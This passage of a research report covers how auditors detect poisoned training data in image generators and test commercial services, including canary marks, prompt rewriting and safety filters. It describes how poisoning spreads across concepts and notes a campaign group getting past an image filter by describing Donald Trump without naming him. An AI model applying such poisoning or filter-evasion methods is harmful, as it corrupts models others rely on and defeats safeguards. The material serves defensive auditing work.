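At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector correctly passes 99.9% of clean images, but more than ten out of eleven flagged images are still clean. Checking all 1.1 million flagged images by eye, at ten seconds each, would take a person about 3,000 hours and reveal little, because the alterations are hard to see.

A test with no false alarms does not by itself rule out a rate like this. If a detector flags none of n clean images, its true false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. So a detector that flags none of 10,000 clean images could still raise about 300,000 false alarms in a billion. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million images known to be clean.

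How much false alarms matter depends on the purpose of the scan. A developer who only wants clean data can discard a million innocent images and lose 0.1% of the collection. An auditor who wants to report that someone attacked the dataset needs far stronger evidence than one flag per image. Even for the developer, the loss could be serious if most false alarms fell on one kind of picture, such as grainy film photographs or heavily textured paintings. The model would then have fewer examples of that style, and concepts with fewer clean examples are easier to poison.

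### Grouping images by meaning

An auditor can make all these checks more effective by applying them to groups of related concepts, partly because an attacker can draw captions from neighbouring concepts. This widens the damage and hides the attack from anyone who counts single words.

Suppose an attacker divides 300 poison samples evenly among "dog" and its 18 nearest neighbours, and each of the 19 words should appear about 40 times in the new data. Every count rises from 40 to about 56. In a list of 2,000 healthy words with the same expected count, about 20 would reach 56 by chance, so no single word stands out. For the group, the auditor can compare the observed total O with the expected total E:

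z = (O − E) / √E

The total rises from 760 to 1,060, which is 11 standard deviations above the expected number. Real captions are less independent than this calculation requires, because one website can supply hundreds of similar ones. The auditor should therefore compare the increase with how much the same group's total varied between earlier batches of data.

Grouping can also make a weak filter useful. In the example, the loss filter would flag 141 of the 300 poison samples and 76 of the 760 clean pairs. That is too inaccurate for deciding which images to delete, since many of the flagged images are clean and the filter would miss more than half of the poison. But it would flag 20% of the group, compared with its usual 10%, and a difference that large in 1,060 images is very unlikely to be chance. Some subjects naturally have a higher loss than others, so here too the right comparison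 is with the same group in older data.

The approach is harder to use on very large collections. "Dog" appears in about 0.1% of the captions in LAION-Aesthetic, or 600,000, and 300 poison samples would be too few to notice among them. That many would probably also do little harm, because Shan and colleagues found that a successful attack needs poison equal to about 2% of the related clean data. For 600,000 clean images, that means 12,000 poison samples, which would raise the share of flagged images from 10% to 10.7%. In a group that size, the increase is far too large to be chance, but a change in the websites the images came from could easily produce it. The 2% figure also comes from a much smaller model. Nobody appears to have tested grouping on poisoned data of any size.

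To form the groups, the auditor can take each concept on a long list and collect the captions that name it or any of its neighbours in a clean model's text embeddings. The best group width is hard to know in advance, so it makes sense to try several. Narrow groups may split the poison between them, while wide ones dilute it with clean data. Grouping by meaning alone would separate "a dragon" from "fantasy art", so the auditor should also group words that often share a caption. If the developer has rewritten the captions, both the old and the new versions are worth grouping, because the rewriting may have moved the poison from one concept to another.

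A flagged group gives the tester a place to start. If the suspicious captions mention dogs, hounds and huskies, the tester can generate images for those words, for more distantly related words such as "wolf", and for matched controls. The word most overrepresented in the captions is the most likely target, though no word would stand out if the attacker spread the captions evenly. The tester may also be able to identify the destination concept by running the flagged images through the generator's compressor and checking which concept's pictures the compressed versions resemble.

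Tests of the model can also narrow the scan of the training data. If the model produces cats when prompted for huskies and wolves, the auditor can scan just the images related to dogs. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, scanning 600,000 images instead of a billion reduces the number of false alarms from 100,000 to about 60, few enough for a person to check where each one came from.

### Who gains from detection

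Better detection gives developers cleaner data, but it also takes away artists' deterrent against unlicensed use of their work. If one automatic scan can find and restore the altered images, using unlicensed work costs developers little more than running the scan.

Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade would act as a "do-not-train" filter even if developers could detect it efficiently. A developer who ignores Nightshade risks a damaged model, whereas existing signals are voluntary. Websites can list what automated collectors should leave alone in a file called robots.txt, and artists can join opt-out lists, but small companies have little incentive to comply and outsiders cannot reliably check whether they do. Nanda (2026) reported in *Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* that scrapers targeted Cara, a social platform for artists, three times in August 2026 even though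 the site carried NoAI tags.

That risk shrinks if the developer can repair the altered images, as LightShed does, and repair is getting easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, found that ordinary image-editing models can remove many kinds of protective alteration. These models did better than LightShed on Mist, a tool that protects artists' styles from imitation, but that comparison doesn't show how well they would work on Nightshade. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that artists need to know "they are still at risk", and her team presents LightShed as a reason to build stronger protection.

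Discarding every altered image gives artists only part of what they wanted. It keeps their pictures out of the model, but the model still works, so the developer has less reason to pay for a licence. LightShed-style detection also affects artists more than saboteurs, because artists mostly use public tools that anyone can run to produce training examples for a detector, while a saboteur can keep a method private.

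An auditor with access to the data could make the do-not-train signal easier to enforce. If the developer keeps both the original download and the final training set, the auditor can run a detector on each. Altered images in the download with no close copy in the training set were probably discarded. If the training set contains the same pictures without the alterations, the developer either restored them or found clean copies elsewhere, and the auditor should be able to tell which from the processing records.

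## How outside auditors test commercial image generators

No outsider appears to have published a test of a commercial image generator for planted corruption or its spread to related concepts. In *Data poisoning*, Thomson and Angus (2023) asked readers to imagine requesting a red balloon from a service such as Midjourney or DALL-E and getting an egg, and suggested that someone may have poisoned the generator. An outsider could run BlackMirror, Li and colleagues' black-box filter, on a commercial service, but its published tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5, whose weights are public.

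Outside auditors have tested commercial image generators for other faults, mainly bias and producing fake election images on request. Several of their methods would also work for detecting whether planted corruption has spread to related concepts.

### Audits of bias and election images

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image with four prompts that mean almost the same thing. Each model produced 400 photorealistic images per prompt, or 3,200 in total, and software estimated the gender, race and age of each person and measured their skin colour. At least 95% of each model's people were classified as white. The share classified as women depended heavily on the model and, for GPT Image 1.5, on the wording:

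| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 0.8% | 86.5% |
| "an individual" | 8.0% | 89.8% |
| "a person" | 36.2% | 99.0% |
| "someone" | 72.5% | 99.5% |

Many commercial services use a language model to rewrite a prompt before the image generator receives it, a step most users never see. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, audited this step in DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 prompts for everyday scenes, such as "a living room", then translated each one and added a place, as in "a living room in Italy". With 31 combinations of language and place, this gave 8,960 prompts for each system and 26,623 images in all. The rewriting changed prompts about the United States least. It changed prompts about non-Western places much more and often added the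 same stereotyped words to unrelated scenes.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compares Google's Imagen-4 Fast with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Flux Schnell. It measures racial classification, skin tone and how much the people within a group resemble each other. The experiments mainly test the auditing method and are not meant to fully assess the three generators.

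Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, tested whether popular AI tools would produce deceptive election content. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that every tool produced convincing fakes, including a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. The testers repeated their image prompts in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) concludes that only one of the companies behind the six generators had made real safety improvements.

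Ahmed singles out OpenAI as having improved. ChatGPT had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round, but in October it consistently answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons. The same month, *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026), by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, reported that OpenAI's new image generator produced images repeating false claims about midterm candidates 80% of the time. Both results could be right, since NewsGuard asked about candidates while the Brennan Center asked about election fraud, and the two groups may have tested different versions.

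Companies seem to respond to audits mostly by changing their products, although it is hard to show that an audit caused a change. In the Brennan Center's first round, ChatGPT's fast mode removed a "fictional" watermark from a fake memo, while another version refused. By October, the fast mode drew a cartoon and the slower one refused outright. Face-analysis software offers a stronger precedent. Balestri notes that after a 2018 audit found large errors for darker-skinned women, the companies it named updated their systems and substantially reduced the gap.

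### What a test for spread can borrow

Urman and colleagues' matched prompts are a good example to follow. "A living room" and "a living room in Italy" differ only in the mention of a place, so a difference between the results is easier to attribute to the place. An auditor testing for spread could likewise put "a husky", "a wolf" and an unrelated control into the same set of scenes.

Balestri's results show that near-synonyms can behave very differently in an ordinary commercial model. GPT Image 1.5 drew women 72 percentage points more often for "someone" than for "a human being", and nobody suspects that this gap was planted. If a model fails on "puppy" but not on "dog", that alone is weak evidence of corruption. Matching is therefore not enough, and the auditor also needs to know how the same words behaved in an earlier version of the model.

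When no earlier version is available, rival generators are a partial substitute. If three draw huskies reliably and a fourth draws cats, the word itself is probably not difficult. But different companies collect images from many of the same websites, so one set of planted images could affect several generators, which makes a failure they all share less informative than a rival's success.

Repeated sampling is the easiest method to adopt for detecting spread. Balestri could estimate a rate to within about five percentage points with 400 images per prompt. Urman and colleagues requested only one image per prompt, which was enough to compare whole groups of prompts but too few to learn much about any single concept. An audit of spread needs more than one image per prompt but fewer than 400.

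The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, ran 40 prompts about the US presidential election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, DreamStudio and Image Creator, and found that the tools produced election disinformation in 41% of cases (CCDH, 2024). It published the prompts, so others could repeat the test. According to WHDH's *Top AI photo generators produce misleading election related images study finds*, at least two researchers had to agree that an image looked realistic and contained no obvious errors.

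Requiring two raters to agree that an image fails reduces false alarms but misses more real failures. Suppose each rater wrongly fails 5% of good images and misses 10% of bad ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will fail 0.25% of good images and 81% of bad ones. The rule suits an auditor who wants strong evidence before accusing a company. Recording both ratings and having a third person settle disagreements is better for estimating how far damage reaches.

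Automatic scoring can also pick up the wrong feature, so people should look at a sample of the images. Balestri found that women in the images often wore blush or warm-toned makeup, which affected the measurements of skin colour.

### Marks that reveal whether a model used a collection

These audits all begin with a finished service, but an image owner can start earlier by planting a harmless mark in the images before publishing them. If a model later reproduces the mark, the owner has evidence that its developer trained it on those images, even if the model never copies a particular picture.

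Ho, Satheesh and colleagues (2026), in *SpectralCanary*, describe a simple way to do this. The owner chooses one private picture, called the canary. Software separates every image in the collection into broad patterns of light and colour, known as low frequencies, and fine detail, known as high frequencies. It then moves the broad patterns slightly towards those of the canary:

X̂ = X + αM(V − X)

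Here X is the original image in frequency form, V is the canary in the same form and X̂ is the marked image. M is a mask that equals 1 for the broadest patterns and falls smoothly towards 0 for fine detail. The strength α is normally 0.02, so no part of the image moves more than 2% of the way towards the canary. The captions stay the same, and marking an image takes about 0.4 seconds on an ordinary processor.

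The owner next trains a small detector to distinguish the marked images from the originals. To audit a suspect model, the owner generates images with it from ordinary prompts and runs the detector on them. The owner then uses a statistical test to check whether the detector scores these images higher than images from models trained on unmarked data.

Ho and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5, fine-tuned on a collection of Pokémon pictures. They also tried three changes a developer might make to the training data: altering the images with standard augmentation, rewriting the captions, and regenerating each picture with another model. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector recognised 91.1% of individual images from models trained on marked data, compared with 73.2% for the next-best method. When the team combined 30 images per model, the detector correctly classified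 94.8% of models on average.

That average combines accuracy of at least 99.6% in seven of the eight settings with only 58.5% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 with image augmentation, where guessing would give 50%. Each setting included only five models trained on clean data. Even if the method had cleared all 40, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 7%, which matters if an owner plans to accuse a company.

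The mark also worked on drawings and on medical, satellite and fashion images. Across five collections, the detector recognised 92.4% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 models trained on marked data, again at a false positive rate of 1%. The detection rate was lowest for satellite images, at 78.9%. The marks hardly affected the quality of generated images, raising FID by an average of 0.05.

Broad patterns seem to work better because generators learn them more readily than faint details. When Ho and colleagues changed images by the same total amount in different frequency bands, low-frequency marks scored higher than high-frequency ones by 17 points on the Pokémon pictures and 89 points on medical images. Broad marks were also hard to remove without knowing the canary, and the attacks that nearly erased them raised FID by more than 25.

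None of this shows that an owner could detect a mark in a commercial generator. The experiments used existing models fine-tuned on small collections, and Ho and colleagues say their results may not hold when a developer mixes a marked collection into a much larger one. A commercial developer may have trained on hundreds of millions of images, and the owner's pictures may be a tiny share of them. Ho and colleagues recommend treating a positive result as statistical evidence that needs independent support.

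### Could harmless marks measure spread?

A mark of this kind might let researchers study spread without making a generator draw the wrong thing. They could mark only the dog pictures in a training set, leave everything else unmarked, and train a second model on the same set with no marks. For each concept c, they would then calculate

R(c) = average detector score for c in the marked model − average detector score for c in the unmarked model

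The subtraction is necessary because some subjects may look more like the canary than others. A snowy husky could score highly just because the canary has pale edges. If R fell steadily from "dog" to "husky" to "wolf" to "truck", the mark would have spread roughly as Nightshade's damage did.

Nobody appears to have tried this, and the mark might not spread the way poison does. Poison replaces the content of a picture, while the mark slightly changes its overall light and colour. A generator could learn that change as a general feature of pictures and apply it to trucks as readily as to huskies. Clean truck pictures would strongly correct a model that had started to draw cats for "truck", but might do less to correct a 2% shift in tone.

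Researchers could use a small model they control to test whether marks spread between concepts in the same way as poison. They would train one copy with marked dog pictures and another with known poison for "dog", then check whether the same concepts were affected most in both. If so, a developer could use marks to estimate how poison would spread in a larger model, where deliberately adding poison would be too risky. If not, owners could still use the marks to detect unauthorised training, but would learn little from them about poisoning.

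Outsiders could not easily run the experiment on a commercial model, because it requires a version trained without the marks. They also should not plant poison in public data as a test, since any damage would reach other users. Even harmless marks raise a question of consent. Ho and colleagues say that anyone modifying a collection should get authorisation, disclose the changes where appropriate and respect the collection's licence, because people who later use the images may not know about the marks.

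### Hidden prompt rewriting

Prompt rewriting can make an auditor think that corruption has spread to related concepts when it hasn't. Suppose an attacker has corrupted only the word "dog", and a user asks for "a puppy". If a language model expands this to "a small, fluffy dog playing on the grass" before passing it on, the generator receives the corrupted word and draws a cat. The error comes from the rewriting, so retraining the generator on pictures of puppies would not fix it.

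Rewriting prompts can also hide damage. If the language model changes "dog" to "a golden retriever in a sunny park", the auditor may unknowingly test a less damaged breed instead of "dog". If it adds a detailed description of a husky's face and fur, that could help a partly corrupted generator draw the right animal.

The auditor's main defence is to record the wording the generator receives. OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation says that when developers use its image generation tool, the main language model automatically revises the prompt and returns the new version in a "revised_prompt" field. Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* describes the same field for its OpenAI image services. Urman and colleagues found that revised prompts were visible through APIs, the interfaces for software developers, but not on the web versions, so an audit should use the API where possible.

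The auditor can use the revised prompts to separate images by whether the suspect word appears in the prompt. If "puppy" prompts fail only when the rewriting adds "dog", there is little evidence that the corruption has spread to "puppy" within the generator. If they fail equally often without "dog", such spread is more likely.

Urman and colleagues also offer a way to measure how much rewriting changes different prompts. They turn the revised prompts into embeddings and calculate

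CMS = 1 − cos(e(p, ∅), e(p, c))

where e(p, ∅) is the embedding of the revised basic prompt and e(p, c) is the embedding of the revised prompt for place c. A higher score means that adding the place changed the revised prompt more. An auditor of spread could compare each original prompt with its revised version in the same way. If the rewriting changes prompts for dog breeds much more than those for controls, a difference in failure rates may come from the wording.

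To test whether revised prompts affected the images, the team took English prompts about the United States, Britain, Australia and India and gave the original and revised versions to SDXL Lightning and Flux-2-Dev, two open models that don't rewrite prompts. By comparing the images, the team found that the rewriting itself introduced stereotypes. The same experiment would help investigate a suspected poisoning. If an open model draws a husky from the revised prompt for "a husky" but the commercial service still returns a cat, the wording is probably not the cause.

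Several related concepts changing in the same way is one of the best signs of planted damage, but prompt rewriting can also cause this by adding the same words to related prompts. If a language model adds "cute, rounded, storybook" to every prompt about a pet, puppies, kittens and hamsters may all turn into cartoons. The auditor can check for this by counting which words the rewriting adds most often to prompts for each group of concepts.

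### Safety filters and quiet substitutions

Commercial services often refuse prompts or block finished images that they classify as unsafe. When a system refused a prompt, Urman and colleagues retried it up to five times. Imagen 4 eventually produced an image for all 8,960 prompts, while DALL-E 3 produced 8,808 and GPT-Image-1.5 produced 8,855. The latter two systems disproportionately blocked political prompts about non-Western or authoritarian countries, so the missing images were not a random sample.

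Retrying refused prompts could hide serious damage if the planted images are offensive. Suppose that 40% of a generator's attempts at "a cat" contain a hateful meme, like the one in the CISPA experiment, and a filter blocks three-quarters of those images. Out of 100 attempts, the auditor would receive 60 good images, 10 corrupted ones and 30 refusals. An auditor who retried without counting the refusals would report a failure rate of 14%, though the generator fails 40% of the time.

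Refusals are also evidence. Few harmless prompts about cats should trigger a safety filter, so a 30% refusal rate would be striking. An auditor should log the first response to every request and compare the refusal rate for related concepts with the rate for controls.

Some services return an image but leave out part of the request without telling the user. When the Brennan Center's testers asked Runway for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, it showed ordinary mail instead. If prompts for "ballot", "ballot box" and "postal vote" all produced images that left out ballots in the same way, an auditor could mistake a safety measure for an attack on "ballot".

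Changing the setting can help distinguish a filter from planted damage. A filter aimed at election fraud should be less likely to remove a ballot from a museum display or a child's drawing. If ballots turn into ordinary letters in those settings too, planted damage becomes more plausible, though the filter may just be crude. Huskies and other harmless subjects are easier to test because companies have little reason to restrict them.

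### Missing random seeds

A number called a seed determines the random noise that becomes a picture. If a model's weights are public, an auditor can give two versions of it the same prompt and seed, then compare the pictures. This removes one source of chance differences, although the pictures may still differ in many ways unrelated to poisoning.

Commercial services may not let auditors fix the random seed. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide lists quality, size, format and compression as adjustable output settings, but not a seed. Balestri left the seed unfixed and relied on large samples instead.

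Without control over seeds, auditors can mistake chance variation for damage to one concept, or miss real damage because of it. They can reduce this risk by generating more images. For example, telling a 22% failure rate from a 5% one takes about 68 images per concept from each version of the generator.

Requesting each image separately is also safer. OpenAI's API can return several images for one request, but they may share a rewritten prompt and so succeed or fail together. In the conversational version, the auditor should start a new conversation for each prompt and set the service to generate a new image. Otherwise, it may edit the previous picture, and a cat from one test could carry over into the next.

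### Changing versions

A company can replace a generator before anyone has finished testing it. Microsoft says that DALL-E 3 was retired on March 4, 2026 and that existing deployments no longer work. Urman and colleagues collected their DALL-E 3 images in January 2025, so nobody can now repeat that part of their audit through Microsoft. Balestri tested OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in early 2026, as did Urman and colleagues. OpenAI's later documentation already covers version 2.5, and its *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* covers version 2.6.

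The Brennan Center's results show how a change in policy can look like spread. Between the spring and October, ChatGPT went from sometimes producing realistic pictures of election fraud to consistently producing cartoons, and the results for a whole family of related prompts changed in the same direction. To an auditor who had only the images, this would look like an attack that had redirected "election fraud" to "cartoon". The company's safety aims are a much better explanation, but someone testing a less obvious subject might not think of a policy explanation.

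Replacing the model partway through an audit can also obscure real damage. If the auditor tests dogs on Monday and controls on Friday, a new version released in between could cause any difference between them. Testing the concepts in random order spreads the effect of such a change across all of them. Running the same small set of control prompts at the beginning and end of each day would help reveal when the change happened.

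Versions of the same product can behave differently even on the same day. The Brennan Center found that ChatGPT's fast mode was more permissive than another version. An auditor should therefore record the date of each image and the model's full name, mode, settings and access route, so that others can check the result.

Images saved from earlier versions may be the only baseline an outside auditor can get, because nobody can generate more after the company withdraws a model. If someone had stored 70 pictures each of huskies, wolves and lighthouses from every major release, an auditor could compare them with pictures from a suspicious new version. A public archive would have to include the prompts, any revised prompts and the refusals, because successful pictures alone would make the old version look better than it was.

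### Cost and terms of use

A narrow audit needs a manageable number of images. Testing 71 concepts takes 4,828 images, fewer than Urman and colleagues collected from any one system, and would cost about $240 at a hypothetical price of five cents per image. Searching 2,000 concepts with 28 images each would take 56,000 images and cost $2,800 at the same price, before paying anyone to judge the results.

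An auditor with little money might test only "dog" and a few famous breeds, and could miss damage to less closely related concepts. Testing many concepts with a few images each would be a better use of the money.

Companies can also control who runs the tests. OpenAI says organisations may have to complete verification before using its GPT Image models. This could discourage abuse, but the company may then know which account belongs to an auditor. There is no evidence here that any company gives auditors better images, but a few volunteers with ordinary accounts could run some of the same prompts to check whether the results match.

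A safety audit can look like misuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate got around restrictions on images of Donald Trump by describing "tall, broad, older US Republican president with thin blonde hair". OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) prohibits using its products to create campaign messaging at scale, including images for or against a candidate. An auditor testing that rule thoroughly would have to request many such images and might break the rule by doing so.

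A test for spread is usually less risky, since few people would object to a request for a husky. Thousands of automated requests could still attract attention, and the planted content may be offensive. If the company closes the auditor's account, the auditor cannot repeat the test on the next version.

### Protecting good-faith testers

One possible solution is a safe harbour, a company's promise not to sue or ban testers who follow agreed rules. Without one, the people most likely to report a fault have a reason to avoid the prompts that would reveal it. They may hesitate to publish findings about a company whose service they need for future work.

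The main objection to exempting researchers from a company's rules is that an attacker could claim to be a researcher, which would make the rules harder to enforce. Requiring researchers to register in advance would help, but the company shouldn't have sole control over who qualifies, because it could exclude its critics. A university or an independent body could approve testers instead.

Auditors who receive protection should accept duties in return. They could use harmless prompts when those are enough, keep offensive images private, and report serious findings to the company before publishing them. Early notice is especially useful in a poisoning case because the company can preserve the current model and training records before an update replaces them. Auditors should also avoid blaming anyone based on images alone.

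A company that receives such a report should be able to repeat the test. To allow this, the auditor can supply every prompt, date, version and refusal, along with the results for controls. Publishing the full set later would let others check the finding and give auditors a baseline for future versions.

### What deeper access would add

Outside auditors could overcome most of these problems without a company's weights. They could learn much more if the company let them choose a fixed model version and seed, see the revised prompts and find out which images a filter had blocked. Temporary access to the previous version would help even more, because it would give them the reference model they normally lack.

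A company could also share internal signals, as in the noise-log contract that Wang and colleagues propose. They suggest that government agencies or platforms offering many companies' models could act as auditors. A platform could refuse to list a model whose developer would not cooperate, but it might lose business by being strict.

When an auditor suspects poisoning, access to the training data would often be more useful than another thousand generated images. An auditor who had found damage around "dog" could ask how many related captions were in each recent batch of data, without seeing the pictures. If the count had jumped, the company could run a detector on those captions and their images and report the results. The auditor would still need to check these results, for example by inspecting a random sample on the company's premises.

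Regulators in the European Union may be able to demand more access than a researcher can. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that can generate images from text counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. That could include the largest image generators but would exclude many small ones.

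Those powers are meant for checking whether a developer complies with the act and for investigating large-scale risks, so a generator that draws cats when asked for huskies is unlikely to be a priority. The act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The summary would help an auditor identify the main image sources but would not reveal a few hundred planted images.

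Six US companies have promised to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. It is not yet clear whether those auditors will examine image generators or training data.
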